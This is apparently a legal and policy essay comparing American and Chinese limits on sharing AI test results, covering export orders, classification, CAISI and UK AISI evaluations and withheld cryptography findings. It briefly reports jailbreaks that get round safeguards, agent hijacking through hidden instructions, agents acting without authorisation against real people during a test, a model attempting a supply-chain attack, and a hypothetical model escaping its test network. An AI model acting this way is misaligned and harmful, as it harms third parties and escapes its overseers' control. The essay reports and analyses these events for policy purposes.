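The government's best reply is that access allows *distillation*, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access therefore gradually transfers some of what the model can do. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this. A piece in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing access to object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. The comparison seems right for an ordinary user who asks a few hundred questions, but it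 is less convincing for an organised campaign whose whole purpose is extraction.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an answer could count as technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking or contract law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

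A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, though legislators also write bills to settle doubts about what existing law allows.

One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored foreign access, and its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The theory behind the June letter therefore remains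 untested in court.

BIS did not settle the matter in November either, although its new rule has "remote access" in the title. The rule covers computing power and does not require a licence for asking a model questions. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which corresponds to several hundred high-end chips. BIS did not, however, declare that using a chip over the internet is an export. The Wiley lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the bureau's older position without overturning it.

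### An emergency measure or a secret order

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body.

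It is reasonable to see the order as an emergency response. Anthropic said the underlying model could find and exploit software weaknesses better than nearly all human experts, and outsiders had just shown officials a way round the public version's safeguards. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, accepts that the government may have had a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though he does not rule out that its response was misguided or disproportionate. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he rejects the idea, popular in Europe at the time, that Washington was deliberately using a "kill switch" against its allies. Commerce also began easing the order after two weeks, once it was satisfied with the safeguards.

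Critics object that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so the public learned the text from a leak to Bloomberg. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends private letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but that an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

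Anthropic reports that in its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If this is correct, the order did not deny the Chinese military anything it could not already get at home. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

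Both readings are partly right, since officials can sincerely fear a cyberattack and still act without a standard. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), written three weeks after access returned, Martijn Rasser argues that officials reached for a blunt instrument because the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks. The emergency reading explains the speed, but not why the order covered Anthropic's British and Canadian engineers. It also doesn't quite fit Kessler's remark to the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. That remark suggests the letter was also a warning to other developers.

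Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a standard by listing models above a stated technical threshold in 0Y521, its temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers could then see whether their models were covered.

### Testing a model with Chinese researchers

The table gives the likely position for a Chinese partner at an unlisted university in the earlier imitation-network test. The last column assumes that Commerce has sent the developer a letter like the one from June.

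| Joint arrangement | No letter in force | A letter covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each side tests its own model and they compare headline scores | No licence | No licence |
| American staff put the Chinese scientists' questions to the model and report the scores | No licence | Probably no licence |
| Chinese scientists question the model over the internet | No licence, unless the answers contain controlled know-how | Licence needed |
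| Chinese scientists study the closed weights | Probably no licence, but no developer is likely to agree | Licence needed |
| American scientists download and test an open Chinese model | Not an American export | Not an American export |

A letter takes effect when the company receives it, so a developer that let the professor use its model in May would not have violated a letter that arrived in June. The letter could still stop a joint test halfway. If Commerce restricts only models with exceptional cyber abilities, most models would stay available for joint work, but the restricted ones would be those that both governments most need to understand. If it acts case by case without a standard, company lawyers cannot tell which models are safe to share and will probably advise against sharing the newest.

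Chinese testers are also in a weaker legal position than other foreigners, because Section 744.22 is meant to keep items from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China. A judge who accepted that access is an export might find the worldwide order unlawful but still uphold one limited to Chinese institutions. A victory for Legion might therefore have helped the company's staff in Canada but not the professor at Tsinghua.

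The exemption of 26 June depended on the employer. Mayer Brown's summary mentions no exclusion by nationality, so a Chinese citizen working for one of the approved American organisations may have been able to use Mythos while a British professor outside them could not. Commerce could in theory approve a joint testing group in the same way, but it would have to vouch for the group's Chinese members, which is hard to imagine for anyone returning to a Chinese government laboratory.

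Anthropic's promises to Commerce add an informal check. A company that has agreed to settle release protocols with the government, under threat of renewed controls, would be foolish to invite a Chinese laboratory to test its next model without asking first. Officials could discourage the test without issuing an order, and the Chinese side would hear only that the company had declined. It might not learn of a formal order either, since these letters are private and another developer could receive one without disclosing it.

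The first obstacle for Chinese users is company policy rather than export law. Anthropic and OpenAI have long declined to offer their models in mainland China, for their own commercial and security reasons. Anthropic's engineers could run Kimi K2.7 to compare it with Fable, but a Chinese scientist who wants to make the same comparison from Beijing needs Anthropic's cooperation.

The arrangement in the table's second row, where American staff run the test, avoids most of these problems, but the Chinese scientists have to hand over their test questions and trust the Americans' scoring. They could check the scoring from the transcripts, though a transcript of a successful attack may need its own licence.

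## Government test results that are classified or withheld

Governments do their own testing of AI models, and some of the people who run or advise on the tests also attend safety talks. A government tester at talks in Dubai may have a result that would interest everyone there but be unable to share it. An official may have classified it, the Atomic Energy Act may have made it secret automatically, or the company that supplied the model may not have agreed to disclosure. Often no law applies, and the testing body has chosen not to publish.

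### Classification

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 governs most classified information in the United States. Only officials with delegated authority can classify something for the first time, and they must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. They may classify information about cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, weaknesses in infrastructure, and science related to national security, so the results of most tests for dangerous AI abilities could qualify.

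To classify information, the government must also own or control it, or have produced or commissioned it. If an American company runs the imitation-network test on its own model at its own expense, officials generally cannot classify the log. They could if a security agency had supplied secret attack tools for the test.

Officials should not classify anything when they have significant doubt about the need. But if a government employee or contractor without the authority to classify produces something that seems to need it, such as a test result, they must send it to an agency that has 30 days to decide and treat it as secret until then.

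The official who classified a result, or that official's successor or supervisor, can declassify it. Outsiders can request a review and appeal to an interagency panel if the agency refuses. Most historically valuable records lose their protection after 25 years, which is too late to help with AI safety talks.

Officials can also share the substance of classified information without declassifying its source. In March 2024 American officials warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. They could warn China about a dangerous AI system in the same way.

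In Britain, the organisation that creates a document decides how to mark it and can remove the marking. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about defence, intelligence or international relations. The institute's staff therefore face criminal penalties for some leaks, as their American counterparts do.

### Nuclear weapons information

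Nuclear weapons information has its own category, *Restricted Data*, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and redefined in the 1954 act now in force. It covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data are "born secret", meaning that no official has to classify them, and they stay secret until the Energy Department decides that publishing them would create no undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree. The 25-year rule does not apply to Restricted Data.

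Read literally, the act would make a chatbot's answer Restricted Data if the model combined published physics papers into a correct weapon design, even if nobody in government had seen it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no appeal court ruled on the principle. The Energy Department still claims the power to classify privately developed information, and in 2001 it classified parts of an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium.

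These rules make nuclear tests unusually hard to discuss. Only experts with a clearance can know whether a model's answer would work, and they are not allowed to say. The Energy Department instructs cleared staff not to comment on the accuracy of nuclear information that is already public, because a comment would tell readers which version to believe. A published test score could also reveal this if readers could work out which answers had earned marks.

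The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since early 2024. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 documentation for Claude 4 that it did not publish the results. NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic's engineers would have little to reveal about the results in a meeting with Chinese scientists.

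In August 2025 Anthropic publicly described a filter, built with NNSA and the national laboratories, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. It was 96 percent accurate in early tests. The nuclear experts had supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's uncleared staff could use, so the company could build and describe the filter without learning the secrets behind it. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to build such filters, though NNSA would have to decide how much of its list they could see.

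The United States shares some nuclear weapons data with Britain under a 1958 agreement. It has no such agreement with China, and one seems very unlikely.

### The tested company's consent

Companies can refuse to give American testers an unreleased model, and government testers, like the private ones discussed earlier, usually have to promise confidentiality to get access. The Trade Secrets Act reinforces that promise, since a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

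The company can remove this restriction by consenting, but its consent does not affect classification, so the government may keep a result secret even when the developer is willing to release it. Officials also sometimes want to publish a warning but hold back because they need the company's cooperation for the next test.

Freedom of information laws provide a limited way to obtain results that a testing body is reluctant to release. Anyone, including a professor in Beijing, can request records from CAISI, the US testing body. The American act exempts classified records and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court read the second exemption broadly, to cover information that a company normally keeps private and has given to the government under an assurance of privacy. British law has similar exemptions, but officials relying on some of them must also consider whether the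 public interest favours release.

If none of these restrictions applies, the head of the testing body or a minister can release a result at any time. They may still hold it back because it is unfinished, embarrassing or likely to help an attacker.

### CAISI and the security agencies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

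NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 included the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

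NIST did not list the 40 evaluations or their findings. A Chinese scientist reading the announcement can learn that the tests happened, but not which models alarmed the testers or whether any failed. CAISI has published a few results about American models. In late 2024, it and the UK institute reported jointly on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so an agreement with a developer does not always prevent publication.

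President Trump added a second route for government testing on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days that focuses on cyber abilities and other national-security concerns. The order does not require a licence. In late June the procedures and the definition of a covered model were still not public, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm questions how voluntary the scheme is, because Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 even though Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model and cooperated with them.

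Even less is public about the NSA's part in testing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models. The article doesn't name the models or give the reasons, and a claim this serious needs confirmation from other outlets. If it is right, American officials have acted on secret test results and kept those actions secret too, so a Chinese delegate would not know enough to ask a sensible question about the results.

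### The UK institute's Zero Energy report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more. On 1 December 2026 it released the results of its hardest cyber test, an imitation company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not.

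| Model | Result | Median time and cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models came up with theories and tested them, and that they wrote new tools or fixed broken ones as they went. This was new to AISI, whose earlier network tests had shown no such behaviour.

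AISI also disclosed the test's weaknesses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same performance. A setup error had also given the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. With these details, a foreign reader can judge how worrying the result is, which would be impossible from the score of seven out of twenty alone.

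Chinese scientists still could not repeat the test exactly, because they have no version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. But they could build a similar network and test a Chinese model on it.

The institute probably found it easier to publish its report because OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated its cyber ability as "Critical", the company's highest level of concern. The report therefore confirmed OpenAI's own assessment. The institute also had a reason to publish, because organisations with weak networks needed to know that such attacks had become cheap.

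AISI has also published less flattering news about itself. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI issued an incident report and followed it in October with an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not publish everything. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, released in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems but mostly presented overall trends, from which readers cannot work out each system's results.

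### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has been most open about Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the findings where appropriate. That September, CAISI released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests.

CAISI tested the models against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take over an AI agent. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based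 on the American models.

Chinese developers can use these results to fix the weaknesses. The results are also useful to Washington. When Lutnick announced them, he presented them as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. That purpose may have influenced the choice of tests, although it does not make the measurements wrong. Other laboratories can check them by downloading the DeepSeek models.

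In July 2026 the British and American bodies tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. That month AISI also published a comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's unpublished tests from 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

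The institutes can easily publish assessments of these Chinese models because anyone can download them, so the institutes need no agreement with the developer and hold none of its secrets. They can also easily publish on American open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed. As a result, Chinese scientists can often read a Western government's assessment of Chinese models but cannot see most of CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

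### A proposal for sharing in three tiers

Testing bodies also have to decide what to tell each other. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and the participants promised to share research and test results "as appropriate". China was not one of the ten founding members, and its nearest counterpart to these institutes did not yet exist.

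Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, suggests how the British and American AI safety institutes could decide what to share. For each piece of information that would be useful to share, they would ask whether it includes a company's sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share it by default. If either is yes, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to one trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on each country's priorities.

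The first three columns of the table give Thurnherr's tiers. The last applies the same reasoning to China.

| Tier | Examples | Sharing with the network | Sharing with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for running tests; software for testing; definitions of an AI incident | By default | By default, since much of it is already public |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods; results shared after a model's release | Case by case | Mostly after publication |
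| "High trust" | Results before release; access to unreleased models; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Not by default, though perhaps with one ally | No, except an outline of an incident that threatens China |

The lowest-risk tier suits exchanges with China surprisingly well. The UK institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so Chinese evaluators can use it without asking permission. Shared definitions of an AI incident would be even more useful, because Washington and Beijing have a channel for reporting incidents but no agreed threshold for using it. The two governments could settle on a definition without either admitting to an incident.

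The middle tier is harder because the danger depends on who receives the information. Thurnherr worries that information given to friendly institutes might leak to a competitor, but many American officials see China itself as the competitor. For example, methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities make tests more accurate, but someone with a stolen or open model could use them to do harm.

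Yet the British have already shared some middle-tier information with China by publishing it. The Zero Energy report contains results from a pre-release test, which the institute disclosed after release. Thurnherr would let the institutes decide whether to disclose such results, because disclosure could damage their relationship with the developer. OpenAI's willingness to work with AISI matters more here than China's access to the report.

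Incident reports are the difficult case in the highest tier. Thurnherr objects to giving the network detailed reports of attacks on AI companies, because the details could help thieves steal a model, but accepts that less detailed reports might be safe to share. A warning between Washington and Beijing could likewise name the system at risk and the steps to protect it without describing how the attacker got in.

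### The cryptography findings

The most important recent case of withheld results began with tests of unreleased models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still publishing its codebreaking work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could explain both safely.

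Later, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

The NSA then asked the companies to stop. Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October, and Google halted its own in November, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI has paused too. The account comes from two anonymous sources, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

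Officials first told the public about the discoveries on 2 December, but their warnings conflicted. In a joint statement, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

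In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement neither announces nor denies a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

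No one has reported that the government formally classified the findings, and it is doubtful that it could have done so outright, because the companies produced them with their own models. The NSA instead relied on a request, which is hard to refuse for companies that watched Commerce shut off Anthropic's models in June. Altman accepted the arrangement, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The companies probably still have the legal right to publish, subject to export rules, but are unlikely to do so without the NSA's agreement.

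Geo News reports that the agency is considering stricter terms, which would require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. In the early 1980s, the NSA had already persuaded many American academics to voluntarily send it their cryptography papers before publication.

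The case for secrecy is strong if secrecy gives defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. Publishing a working method before then would help criminals as well as spies. But the delay may be short. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and the companies' discussions with the administration had started in the summer. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to do the research that American ones have stopped, since there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

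The companies' most useful advice to China was their public recommendation that everyone adopt post-quantum cryptography. They have not named the vulnerable algorithms, so Chinese banks and hospitals, like American ones without inside information, cannot tell which systems to replace first. Chinese cryptographers have an additional reason to be suspicious, because the NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes and it would benefit if Chinese systems stayed vulnerable. VandeHei mentions no notice to Beijing through the incident channel. Such a notice would add little if it only repeated the public warning, and naming the algorithms would tell Chinese code-breakers where to look.

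## Where the two sets of limits are alike and where they differ

Someone who thinks Western participants are about as constrained as Chinese ones can argue it in three steps:

1. Both sides restrict what participants may disclose.
2. The restrictions resemble each other in scope and force.
3. The difference in freedom to speak is therefore smaller than people assume.

It is possible to accept the opening step and still reject the conclusion, so each step needs its own test.

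### Restrictions on both sides

Chinese engineers have to keep their employers' secrets as well as the state's, so the two sets of limits overlap more than the usual contrast between Chinese state secrecy and Western company secrecy suggests. A leak of trade secrets can lead to a criminal case in China once the losses or illegal gains exceed 300,000 yuan (about $41,000), according to China Services Info's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025). China's Criminal Law also has a separate offence of illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign body, much like the one in the American Economic Espionage Act.

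Both governments also control travel, though to very different degrees. Americans with security clearances need approval for private trips abroad, as do Chinese staff whose jobs involve state secrets. The State Department can revoke a passport on national-security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld that power in a 1981 case involving Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff. But an engineer without a clearance at an American AI company needs no government permission to fly to Dubai.

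China tightened its exit rules on 15 September 2026, when State Council Order No. 841 took effect. The commerce ministry and other central departments may now bar citizens from leaving for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The English translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives no maximum length for such a ban, although the order caps two other kinds at three years.

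Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the order narrowly. They stress that a person must have committed a violation, not just hold a sensitive job, and that an employer's refusal to return a passport is different from a formal exit ban. That fits the text, but officials seem to want more control than the text gives them. According to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Bloomberg story from late September, agencies had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even though the new provision does not cover a spouse who has broken no export rule.

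### How closely the rules match

The table sets the Chinese rules beside the three kinds of limit on Western participants, using American law for the two government columns.

| | Chinese secrecy, espionage and technology-export law | Western company confidentiality | US export rules | US classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Legislature and State Council; ministries and secrecy officials apply it | The company, backed by trade-secret law | Commerce and State departments | Authorised officials; Congress for nuclear weapons data |
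| How clear it is | Export catalogue fairly specific; secrecy and espionage terms vague | Broad but clear | Detailed, but unclear about access to AI models | Listed categories, applied by judgement |
| Can it apply after the fact? | Yes: officials can rule during an investigation that unmarked material was secret | Partly: a court decides later whether something was a trade secret | Partly: BIS can decide later that know-how was controlled, but a private letter binds only from receipt | Rarely, except for nuclear weapons data, which are secret from the start |
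| Penalty | Up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases; detention, fines or exit bans for lesser breaches | Dismissal and damages; up to 15 years for trade-secret theft meant to help a foreign government | Up to 20 years if wilful; civil fines without intent | Up to 10 years for most leaks; life, or rarely death, for giving defence secrets to a foreign government |
| Can a court review it? | Some penalties, but secrecy officials decide what was secret | Yes | Trials for people charged; very limited review of the order itself | Yes, but judges usually defer to officials |
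| Licence or release | Export licences; secrecy rulings for organisations that handle secrets | The company's consent | Licences and classification rulings | Declassification, which anyone may request |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential reports to officials | Reports to officials under California law; sometimes public disclosure in the EU | No special protection | Reports to cleared inspectors and congressional committees |
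| Publication allowed by default? | Yes, unless secret or export-controlled; bodies that handle secrets must check first | No | Yes under the EAR; doubtful under the ITAR | No |

The two governments' classification systems are similar on paper. The Chinese law, as given in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), generally limits secrecy to ten years for the lowest grade, twenty for the middle one and thirty for top secret, though officials can extend these periods. American officials also default to ten years when they cannot set an earlier release date. Both governments can discipline officials who classify things they shouldn't, though China can do so only if the consequences are serious. The heaviest penalties are also similar. The US Espionage Act allows life imprisonment, and in a few circumstances death, for giving defence information to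 a foreign government.

The two sets of limits are less alike for less sensitive material. A missing secrecy mark protects a Chinese researcher less than the State Secrets Law suggests. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation that took effect in 2001, judges must convict people who illegally give a foreigner unmarked material that they knew, or should have known, concerned national security. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* translates the key articles. The same crime covers "intelligence", which the court defined as matters concerning national security or interests that are not public. Supplying intelligence, or one secret of the lowest grade, usually brings up to five years in prison. A middle-grade secret brings five to ten years, and a top secret at least ten.

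An American who reveals an unclassified, unpublished test score commits no comparable offence unless the score is a trade secret or controlled know-how. The closest US equivalent is the restriction on nuclear weapons data, which covers one narrow subject.

American courts offer limited help against export controls. Congress exempted BIS's export decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer who objects to an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June must therefore argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Someone accused of a criminal breach has more protection, because a jury must find that the breach was wilful. In China, judges leave the central question of whether the material was secret to the secrecy administration.

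The two sets of limits differ most on publication. An American company can put most unclassified know-how outside the EAR by posting it online. Harvard Law Review links this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Chinese companies can also publish, and many do, but they have no equally clear rule that publishing ends the state's interest in the information.

### Two evaluators in Dubai

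Suppose the American engineer meets a Chinese counterpart in Dubai. Both work for private developers and have run the imitation-network test on their employers' models. Neither has a clearance or a post involving state secrets, and the Chinese company is not on the Entity List. Each wants to share four things with the other.

Neither the American nor the Chinese researcher needs permission to explain a published method. The American can get into trouble only by going beyond the paper, for example by answering a question with an unpublished technique for getting more out of a model. Sharing it requires the employer's consent and perhaps a licence.

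The Chinese engineer faces the same risk from the employer and a very slight extra one from the state. According to Dui Hua, an American human-rights group, the historian Xu Zerong received 13 years in prison for sending a South Korean scholar photocopies of 1950s books about the Korean War. Xu didn't know that officials still classified the books as top secret. A recent journal article on testing AI is very different from an old restricted book, so the engineer could reasonably ignore the case.

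American and Chinese engineers both need their employer's consent to reveal an unpublished headline score. An American who reveals it without consent risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and in theory a trade-secret prosecution. A Chinese engineer faces the same risks from the employer, and must also consider whether the score counts as intelligence. The authorities don't have to answer that question beforehand, because a company with no secret work has no right to a ruling. A company lawyer can give an opinion, but it doesn't bind the authorities. No known prosecution concerns an AI test score, and losing the employer's trust or a passport seems more likely than prison.

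The American and their Chinese counterpart face the most similar limits on sharing test questions and transcripts. The American needs the employer's consent and, if a transcript contains a new attack tool, a BIS licence. Sharing that transcript without the licence could lead to prison or a civil fine.

The Chinese engineer also needs the employer's consent, and may need approval from the cyberspace authority if the transcripts are important data, or from the commerce ministry if they contain controlled technology. Under China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, if the model found an unknown flaw in a foreign company's router, the engineer could tell the manufacturer but no other foreigner. The American exclusion for repairing vulnerabilities makes a similar distinction. A Chinese engineer who breaks these rules may face fines, prosecution or, since September, a ban on leaving the country.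 An American would face no exit ban, but could be imprisoned for longer than the five-year maximum that usually applies to Chinese "intelligence".

The last item is *news of an incident*, such as a model getting out of its test network and into someone else's computers. Again, both engineers need their employer's consent. The American needs no licence to say that the incident happened, but might need one to share technical details. If the company refuses consent, the American may be able to warn California or federal officials with legal protection, but could be fired and sued for warning the Chinese engineer directly.

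A Chinese operator must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, under measures in force since November 2025. Staff can also report threats to network security themselves, and officials must keep their identities confidential. Once officials know about the incident, they may classify it, and telling the American would then be a crime. China treated death tolls from natural disasters as state secrets until 2005, and Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, lists their declassification among the reforms of the secrecy system. Officials can therefore make one kind of bad news public while keeping other kinds secret.

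The safest advice for both engineers is to tell their own government and hope that it uses the incident channel.

### A difference in kind

Critics of the mirror argument can accept most of these similarities and still object that the two sets of limits differ in kind. American engineers answer mostly to their employers, under contracts that both sides have read, while Chinese engineers also answer to officials who can decide later what a vague criminal law meant.

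The case of Xue Feng supports them. Xue, an American citizen working for a US consultancy, was sentenced to eight years in prison in July 2010 for obtaining geological reports and a commercial database of more than 30,000 oil wells. Chinese officials had classed the reports as intelligence and each well's coordinates as confidential. A consultant buying market information had little reason to expect prison. Dui Hua says that other countries generally publish such data and that 2,000 of the wells were outside China or already widely known.

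Xue's case is old, though, and it concerned oil, so it shows what Chinese courts have accepted but not how much danger AI researchers face now. Dui Hua's estimate that China has indicted more than 1,000 people a year since 2015 for endangering state security doesn't measure that danger either, because the category contains twelve offences, including subversion, and the government publishes no breakdown.

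American prosecutors have also pursued scientists on weak grounds. Under the China Initiative, they charged Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, with hiding ties to a university in Beijing. His trial ended in a hung jury in June 2021, and the judge acquitted him that September. By then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The acquittal came too late to spare him most of the harm, but it was public and other researchers could read the reasons for it, a chance Chinese scientists rarely get.

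People in the United States can also talk about the restrictions themselves. Anthropic, members of Congress and a customer all openly challenged the June order, whereas China's passport controls became known through anonymous sources. An American in Dubai can usually explain that a government order prevents an answer, so the other side at least knows what the obstacle is. A Chinese participant may not feel safe saying even that. Americans haven't always been free to discuss restrictions either, since OpenAI's old exit agreements forbade former staff to admit that the agreements existed.

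### The same silence

Defenders of the mirror argument can reply that the reason for silence matters little to the other side, because an American whose legal department hasn't responded and a Chinese engineer whose employer advised caution both fail to show a transcript.

The two sides are also getting increasingly similar advice before travelling. Song and Guan give Chinese companies much the same advice as an American export lawyer would. They tell companies to sort travelling staff by risk, keep written records and set "clearly defined information boundaries". They also ask whether remote access or a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad, and single out AI researchers for particular attention.

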